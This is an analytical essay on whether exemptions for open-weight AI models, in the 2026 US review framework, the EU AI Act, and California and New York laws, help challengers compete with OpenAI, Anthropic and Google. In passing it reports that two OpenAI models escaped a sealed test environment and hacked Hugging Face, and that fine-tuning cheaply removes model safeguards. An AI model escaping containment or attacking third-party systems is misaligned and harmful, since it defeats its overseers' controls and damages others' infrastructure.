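# Do exemptions for open AI models help challengers against the leading labs?

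## Open models, closed models and the question of who gains

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Governments often treat the two kinds of model differently, and some rules exempt downloadable models from a duty that applies to the others. The clearest example is a US government scheme, completed in August 2026, for testing certain powerful models before release. It covers only models that the public cannot download.

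An exemption for open models may affect competition as well as safety. The incumbents are the leading sellers of closed models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the challengers are the developers trying to catch up with them, many of whom publish their models. Whether an exemption moves business from incumbents to challengers depends partly on what a developer gives away when it publishes a model and how it earns money afterwards.

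### What a developer publishes

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how it answers a user's prompt. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen material. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) give the example of retraining a general-purpose model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, as outsiders have done with Meta's Llama models to make versions such as "badLlama".

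An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with weights, code and information about the data, under a licence that lets anyone freely use and modify them. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed partner, and outsiders can only send it requests, though some developers let customers fine-tune models on the developer's servers and within its rules.

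Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight. Someone with only the weights can adapt a model to a task but cannot rebuild it from scratch or change its basic design. Nobel and colleagues argue that no outside engineer could have used Llama 2 to build a competitor to Llama 3, because Meta had not released the training data. By their argument, open weights help firms that build products on a model much more than they help would-be rival developers. The firms building products still have to wait for the original developer to release the next generation.

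Licences further limit who can gain from open models. Llama 3.2's licence barred any company with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without Meta's agreement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces that a more recent model has a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, though evidently not all, use it for free.

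In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, from computing hardware and data to weights and the people involved, each of which can be more or less open. They find that the main US policy documents deal almost only with the weights, and that the European Union's AI Act uses a similarly simple idea of openness. The weights therefore matter most for exemptions, because a developer who publishes them can often claim the legal benefits of openness while withholding much else.

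### How each kind of developer earns money

The developer of a closed model sells app subscriptions and access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Because nobody can get the model elsewhere without the developer's consent, the developer sets the price and can try to recover the cost of training.

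An open-weight developer gives up that control and needs some other advantage. Several still sell access to their models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave it up to twelve days of sales before others could download the model. It charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI's launch page, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, also advertises a coding tool, a research agent and a slide maker.

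Amazon earns its money from services related to its open model, Amazon Ergo. Customers can download the weights for free or rent the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A faster version runs on Amazon's own chips, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). A free model that brings customers to a paid cloud can be worth its training cost even if nobody pays for the model itself. Much the same reasoning applies to Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models and sells the chips on which most models run.

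Open models also create business for hosts, companies that run an open-weight model on their own servers and sell access to it. Hosts exist because large models are awkward to run at home. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta presents it as a feat that the model fits on two top-end Apple desktops with a terabyte of memory between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights. Meta lists Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten among the firms that offer its model. A host has no training bill to recover, so it can undercut the developer, and customers who switch from a closed model to an open one may well end up paying a host. Google's cloud also distributes the weights of Muse Spark Open, so even an incumbent can earn something when a customer picks a competitor's open model.

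Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also links the two kinds of developer. It requires only access to the other firm's service, and it saves a challenger some of the work an incumbent has already done, though how much is disputed. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, grants that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up on standard tests but calls it no panacea, and predicts that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

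The same post treats money as the deciding factor. It says it is still unclear which business strategies can support open releases, and expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble before others, perhaps in 2026. If that is right, an exemption that saves a challenger some weeks of testing does little about its main problem, which is funding new models while giving them away.

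### Why regulators treat the two differently

The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after release. The developer can monitor how customers use the model, change its behaviour quickly, cut off an abusive account or withdraw the model altogether. For example, Anthropic had two versions of its Mythos model shut down earlier in 2026, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026).

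Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, the developer can take down the original file but not the copies, and a corrected version replaces the old one only where users choose to install it. Safeguards inside the model do not last long either. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing them at under $200 for a determined person.

This irrevocability supports opposite conclusions about regulation, depending on when a duty applies. An open-weight developer cannot fulfil duties that apply after release, such as monitoring use or patching faults. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained such duties, and Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not have met them. Applying such a law equally to everyone would in practice forbid open release, so an exemption, or at least a different duty, is hard to avoid.

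An open-weight developer can submit a model for testing before release as easily as a closed one can, and the test matters more because the weights cannot be recalled afterward. Irrevocability therefore cannot justify the American exemption, which concerns this kind of testing. The reasons officials and reporters give are mostly about industrial policy. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration that wants to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. According to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that the government intends to support the country's open-source AI developers.

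Interconnects argues that if one country restricts open models, another will eventually train and publish similar ones, which will enter the first country's market with less oversight than before. This argument for leaving open models alone is strongest against outright bans. A test that takes a few weeks and leaves the developer free to publish afterwards is much less likely to drive the work abroad.

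### The developers in December 2026

There are few incumbents. OpenAI sells the GPT models, Anthropic the Claude models and Google the Gemini models. In a survey, Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models through APIs. It found the open-weight market far more crowded, though adoption was concentrated on a few models.

The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025 for a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Z.ai publishes the GLM models, and the e-commerce group Alibaba publishes the Qwen family. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also lists the phone maker Xiaomi among the recent contenders. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones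 by about three months according to Raschka, and have trailed by four months on average since January according to the research group Epoch AI.

In the West, Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral publish weights, as do smaller firms such as Arcee AI. Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which it describes as a "fully open-weights model" (Amazon, 2026). Raschka ranks Ergo first among American open-weights models.

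The open-model developers on this list include Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba, which are among the biggest technology companies in the world. Some of them have far more money than Anthropic or OpenAI. Several firms release both open and closed models. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Google has its open Gemma models alongside Gemini, and OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. If an exemption applies to open models regardless of who develops them, it therefore helps incumbents that publish them as well as challengers.

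Companies' positions on regulation follow these interests fairly closely. Guancha reports that 25 companies and institutions, including Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Meta, signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. Google, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models. His call may reflect concern for safety or an attempt to raise rivals' costs, and the signatories' positions may likewise reflect the public interest or their own.

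### Three views of who gains

The claim is that an exemption helps challengers compete by sparing them burdens that incumbents bear. Ramkumar offers some support for it. The American review is voluntary, but industry executives have said that skipping it would be risky, and the firms most likely to face it are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI also delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework. But OpenAI was waiting for the rules to be finished, so the delay is little evidence of how burdensome the review will be once it is settled.

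Even if review made closed models much later or more expensive, the exemption would help challengers only if open models were close enough substitutes for customers to switch, and customers did so. Those challengers would also have to face review without the exemption. The review applies only to models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, so a challenger whose models fall below that threshold avoids it whether or not it publishes their weights. According to Ramkumar's sources, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit even their closed models.

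This last point leads to a rival view, that the exemption changes little. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote in August that open models did not yet match the advanced capabilities of the top American ones. If so, the exemption mostly covers models that would have fallen below the threshold anyway. The exemption also might not last. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply. But this view depends on a capability gap that may close. The best open models are a few months behind, so the exemption could start to matter quite suddenly.

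Others fear that the arrangement harms the developers it exempts. More than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, which officials had previewed to selected companies but not to most smaller and open-source developers. The coalition warns that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that a company that knows the terms of a review can build for them, while one that does not has to guess. Publishing the framework would answer most of this complaint. An exempt developer has little need to know the terms today, but would need them if the government later extended the review to open models. Even if the framework were published, exempt developers could lose out if customers came to treat a government test as a mark of quality and those developers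 had no access to it.

Deciding between these views requires knowing what the United States and other governments exempt, and how a review burdens and benefits a developer. It also depends on the size of the gap between open and closed models, and on how customers and developers respond when only one kind must be reviewed. Choosing a rule then requires weighing any gain in competition against the loss in safety.

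## Find out what the United States exempts

The exemption for open models is in an unpublished government framework, not in any published American law or order. Officials wrote the framework to carry out an executive order on reviewing powerful AI models, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order's text is public, but officials have shown the framework only to selected companies, in a preview on 4 August. Nearly everything outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, so its terms are less certain than the order's.

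### The order of June 2026

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count after consulting other officials.

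The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold and, if it is, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A utility or a bank, for example, could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

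The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to these trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage can last. A developer that follows the whole sequence could therefore wait longer than 30 days to release its model to the public.

The same section of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or publishing AI models. The disclaimer stops officials from citing the section as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not restrict powers the government holds under other laws.

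The order does not separate open models from closed ones. Its threshold depends only on a model's abilities, and an open-weight developer could follow the same steps as a closed one, letting the government test the model and trusted partners patch their systems before publishing the weights. Officials therefore chose the exemption when they wrote the framework, and they could probably reverse it without a new order.

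### The three-part test in the framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest account a day later, based on several people briefed on that day's meetings. They said a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Three people separately told Dahlkamp and colleagues that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

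Other outlets reported the same thing. Their sources probably attended or heard about the same few meetings, so the accounts are not fully independent. But they agree closely enough that the exemption itself is hardly in doubt. Its exact wording is much less certain, because reporters have paraphrased it and outsiders cannot check the paraphrases.

The accounts differ slightly in how they describe the requirement that a model be closed. Xinhua, drawing on American media, describes the covered models as closed, proprietary and American. Dahlkamp and colleagues' sources put open-weight models alongside open-source ones, so it seems a developer can qualify for the exemption by publishing the weights, without revealing its training data or code. None of the accounts explains whether a restrictive licence would disqualify a model, as it might for Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has limited commercial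 terms.

Outsiders cannot download any model before its release, so a pre-release test of openness has to rely on what the developer plans to do. An American company might do as Moonshot AI did and sell a model through its API for twelve days before publishing the weights. Officials would have to decide whether that model was open from the start or closed until the weights were published.

According to Axios' sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that developers and the White House might interpret the term differently. The exemption's effect depends on whether the standard is fixed or moves with the best models. If it is a fixed score on a hacking test, open models will reach it some months after closed ones do, and the exemption will then spare them a review. If it means matching the best model available, an open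 model that is always a few months behind will never meet it, so the exemption will make no difference.

The order refers to a threshold on a benchmark, which suggests a fixed score, though the agencies could raise it. But the threshold may instead move as the leading models improve. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the think tank Center for American Progress, describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, and calls "frontier" a moving, relative benchmark. This is Conner's description, and the government's may differ.

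"National security risk" has no clear definition either. It may be another name for the order's cybersecurity threshold. Xinhua's account would fit that reading, since it mentions only ability in cybersecurity and hacking, and no separate test of risk. Or the term may call for a further judgement, which would let officials skip a very capable model they considered safe, or call in a model because of some other danger, such as help with biological weapons.

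An episode in June, before the framework existed, suggests that officials do not rely on test scores alone. OpenAI released an updated model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Yet OpenAI was able to release its model while Anthropic was under federal restrictions, and Axios could not establish why in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The two companies may have differed in their safeguards or in whom they let use the models, and a single benchmark is weak evidence for comparing the models.

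Companies do not seem to have learned much more at the August meetings. *SCOOP* (Mitchell 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, cites two sources who said some in the industry felt they had received little guidance. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody understood well what would put a model "in the penalty box". The order does at least allow developers to ask when they are in doubt.

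Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the review anyway, according to Axios' sources. The exemption therefore affects only open models that meet the other two conditions.

### What happens during the 30 days

According to Axios' sources, the model would sit in a high-security environment during the review, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. It is unclear from the account whether these employees would work for the government or the developer. The order calls for protection against insider risk and theft of intellectual property when the government receives a model, which suggests that the limits apply at least to officials. If they also applied to the developer's staff, the review would be a much greater burden, because engineers could not easily keep working on the model in the meantime.

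Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to the actual product, but it also puts the 30 days at the end of development, when the developer could otherwise be preparing to sell.

A review at this stage cannot prevent harm that a model does earlier. In late July OpenAI disclosed that two of its strongest models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July. A developer of open-weight models could have the same kind of accident before publishing anything, so this danger is no reason to treat the two groups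 differently.

A separate clause reportedly provides that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. The definition keeps open models out of the review before release, while the clause assures developers and users that officials will not use the framework against a model people have already downloaded. If the government later rewrote the definition to include open models but kept the clause, an open-weight developer would face a test before release but no restriction under the framework afterwards.

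Chinese models are outside the review for a further reason. The framework depends on developers cooperating with the US government, and Chinese companies have little cause to do so. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Any limits on these models would have to come from elsewhere. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several that the administration has considered:

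- an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
- the Entity List, with which the Commerce Department can cut a foreign company off from American business unless it grants a licence;
- restrictions based on supply-chain security;
- an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

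In August the administration had not settled on any of these. Ending the exemption would therefore add a review for Meta, Nvidia or Amazon, if their open models were strong enough, but change nothing for Moonshot and Alibaba. The strongest open-weight challengers are Chinese, and the exemption itself does little for them because their advantage comes from being outside the framework's reach.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, nonetheless told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted how far the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap, and concluded that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. If he is right, the policy is partly meant to help challengers against the incumbents. But Chan inferred this motive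 from the outcome, and officials' public remarks are about supporting American open-source developers.

### How voluntary the review is

An exemption from a truly voluntary review would matter little, since any developer could decline to take part. Several analysts argue that developers of the strongest closed models are not free to decline, and their main evidence is two events in June.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with built-in safeguards against misuse, only three days earlier. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware explains that the company had no way to enforce this among its users, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Both returned on 1 July,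 after nineteen days off the market.

Anthropic's models were still offline when two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next release, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the model was to go only to a small set of "government-approved partners" before any wider launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June.

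In its own announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI confirms that the government asked for a limited preview, but describes the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials approved the list or only that they saw it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. The delay lasted about two weeks. According to DW, general release followed on 9 July, after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives.

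The administration denies that it approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted", an official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official said the June order bars mandatory licensing. But the order's disclaimer is only that one section does not authorise licensing, and the Commerce Department did not need that section to act against Anthropic.

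Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement, because it invokes no statute that would allow one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That lack of authority protects a company from punishment under the order itself, but gives less protection against export controls, which rest on separate legislation.

Critics from different political camps have reached similar conclusions. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order in effect an involuntary licensing or preapproval system, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Conner, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. Conner sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every frontier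 model developer, and believes OpenAI agreed to the government's request with that threat in mind.

The order of events makes this plausible, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, including its own worries about the model. Both cases also came before the framework was finished. Neither shows what would happen to a company that refused to submit a model, since Anthropic's models were already on sale when the government acted and OpenAI did as it was asked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably take a serious risk by refusing, but whether that amounts to licensing remains an open question.

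On that view, the exemption has some value because it removes a request that would be hard to refuse. It also spares open-weight developers some uncertainty. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reports.

The exemption does not protect open models from the kind of action the government took against Anthropic in June. As reported, it limits only the framework, and the government acted without one. Officials alarmed by an unreleased open-weight model might do the same. Acting after release would achieve little, because copies would already be on other people's computers, so officials may have a reason to step in early. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts an AI model,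 and explicitly includes open-weight models.

### Whether the exemption still stands

The exemption looked temporary from the day companies learned of it. According to Mitchell's sources, officials told industry representatives at the meetings on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Some participants said the guidance lacked detail because the framework was meant to change as the technology developed.

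On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Eight days after the briefing, officials had reportedly moved from considering a change to preparing one. PYMNTS says the change would reverse, or at least soften, the position that companies had just heard.

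It is unclear in December 2026 whether the administration has made the change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions. Because the text is secret, officials could have changed it without public notice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

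Recent releases do not show which version of the rule applies. Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo both came out after the August briefing, but they trail the best closed models. They might have gone without review under the August version because they were open, or under the reported plan because they were not at the frontier.

The reported plan would also leave very little of the exemption. Closed models below the frontier already escape review, so if open models face review once they reach the frontier, publishing the weights will no longer spare a developer from it. Open models would keep an advantage only if officials set a higher threshold for them than for closed models, or were slower to recognise that an open model had reached it. The August version is therefore the one to examine for effects on competition, though it may last only until an American open-weight model is good enough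 to benefit from it.

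## Compare the lines other laws draw: openness, size and computing power

The American exemption for open models, as reporters have described it, matters only at the frontier, because weaker models are not reviewed anyway. The European Union's AI Act instead exempts open models from some duties while they are well behind the frontier and removes the exemption once they become powerful. A challenger with an improving open model would therefore lose the European exemption before it began to benefit from the American one.

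California and New York do not exempt open models. A developer's duties there depend on its revenue and how much computing power it used in training. A US export rule of January 2025 controlled closed weights but not published ones, though in one respect it would have let incumbents benefit from a rival's open release.

### What an open model escapes in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and for AI systems, the products that people build from them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(12) excludes systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, and Article 50 requires, among other things, that people know when they are talking to a chatbot.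 Many products built on language models are chatbots, so this exclusion does little to help their makers.

The relief for model developers comes from two other provisions. Article 53 gives the developer of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to firms that build systems on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
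- publish a summary of the content used in training.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, exempts developers of open-source models from keeping the documentation or informing other firms (paragraph 2). Article 54(6) also exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

Open developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright. The exemption does spare them two sets of documents and perhaps the cost of a representative, so the French consultancy inno3 slightly overstates the case in *Open Source and AI* when it calls the exclusion of open AI "largely formal". But a careful open-weight developer writes much of this documentation anyway, so that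 people can use the model, and none of these duties involves official approval before release. The exemption therefore saves a challenger some paperwork but does not give it a head start over a closed competitor.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives two conditions, that the model is open source in this sense and that it is not a model with systemic risk.

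The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the open-source exemption to any model whose licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies above a certain number of users to get special permission. A developer may still require credit and, within reason, forbid clearly dangerous uses. Llama 3.2 would have failed because of its user limit, and Muse Spark Open may well fail too because of its limited commercial terms. Meta could therefore count as an open-weight developer in the United States but not qualify for the exemption in Europe.

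The guidelines also exclude models that the developer monetises. Monetising includes charging for the weights, charging companies while letting academics use the model for free, and offering access only through a platform that charges or shows advertising. Developers can offer optional paid services alongside a free model, so they can probably sell API access to a model that anyone can also download. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights, which is harder to reconcile with the guidelines because the model was not yet open.

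Firms that adapt someone else's open model get separate protection. The guidelines' rough rule is that a firm takes on a developer's duties for a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### How the European exemption ends

The exemption for models stops when a model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as the compliance guide *GPAI models* notes. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which it published in 2024, had 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

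6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

More than two years ago, an open-weight model was already at almost four times the European computing threshold. Many newer models use only some of their weights on each token, and the formula counts only those active weights, so a very large model can have a surprisingly small computing total.

Above the line, an open-weight developer must provide all the documents from which it was previously exempt. Article 55 also requires it to test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. Under Recital 104, openness is not a sufficient reason for exemption. A closed developer has the same duties but can fulfil some of them more easily because it keeps control of its model after release. Equal treatment may therefore burden open-weight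 developers near the frontier more than incumbents.

The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the line based on other criteria, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Commission can also move the line.

It has reason to consider doing so. According to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures, the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A developer that trained a model with 10²⁴ operations today and kept up that pace would reach the European line of 10²⁵ in about nineteen months. The highest estimate in the data, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 94 times that line. A challenger could therefore lose the exemption while using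 roughly a hundredth of the leader's computing power.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show how strictly it will interpret licences. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act was mainly about delaying the rules for high-risk systems and did not change the exemption for open models.

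### California and New York look at size

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet most of the law's duties. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same two thresholds in its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI.

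Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's S. 8828 exempts a model for being open. SB 53 mentions open source only in a list of groups whose views the state's technology department must consider before it recommends new definitions. S. 8828 does not mention open source, and its exceptions are for academic research at New York universities and for Empire AI, a research consortium. Both laws define deploying a model to include making it available for "modification" and "copying", which covers publishing its weights.

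Openness does affect a few of the duties. A large developer must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering, which serves no purpose once it has published the weights. Reporting incidents is harder for an open-weight developer, which may never learn what people do with the model on their own computers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. Since both periods start from what the developer knows, neither law makes it monitor every copy.

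When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act, her memorandum allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model that an unaffiliated party has modified (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). S. 8828 contains no such provision, so open-weight developers may have to rely on the state's future rules.

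SB 53's duties are fairly light. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new frontier model by the time the model is released. It must also report to the state on risks from using its models internally. It needs no permission to release a model and faces no waiting period. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Even serious accidents can fall outside the reporting duty, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's models in July. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, considers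 this gap a mistake.

New York adds some costs, though the sums are small for Google or Meta. Large developers there must file a disclosure statement every two years and together pay for the office that administers the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

A start-up whose model is over the computing threshold but whose revenue is under $500 million has far less to do. It must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical incidents. SB 53's civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. According to a September 2025 analysis from the California Assembly, the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents'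 concerns.

A closed start-up gets the same relief as an open one. Meta, Amazon and Alibaba get none, however many models they publish, because their revenues are far above the threshold. A start-up controlled by a large company also loses the relief, because the two firms' revenues are counted together, but one with a large company as a minority investor keeps it. Revenue is a better test than openness if the aim is to help small newcomers against Google and OpenAI. But a revenue test gives no relief to the rich companies that can most easily afford to train competing models, which is a drawback if the aim is to bring strong competitors into the market from any source.

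Neither law appears to cover hosts, because both define a frontier developer as someone who trained the model. They also don't appear to cover a firm that fine-tunes another company's open model with modest computing power of its own.

The original RAISE bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, measured a developer's size by its spending on computing power, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models. The amended act has no rule on distillation, so a challenger that trains a model on an incumbent's outputs now seems to be covered only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

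### A US export rule that applied only to closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an export rule on advanced chips and AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send much of the world the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not control published weights.

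The rule also did not apply to any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. If a challenger had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, that would have let every incumbent export closed models below that figure without a licence.

This makes sense for security, since guarding a closed model achieves little when anyone can download one at least as powerful. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models applies the same idea to theft by exempting developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one already open to download. But part of the competitive benefit goes to the incumbents.

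The official notice from BIS gave exporters 120 days before they had to comply with most of the export rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Companies therefore never had to comply with most of it, so it provides no evidence of how such an exemption affects competition in practice.

### Capable models below the computing threshold

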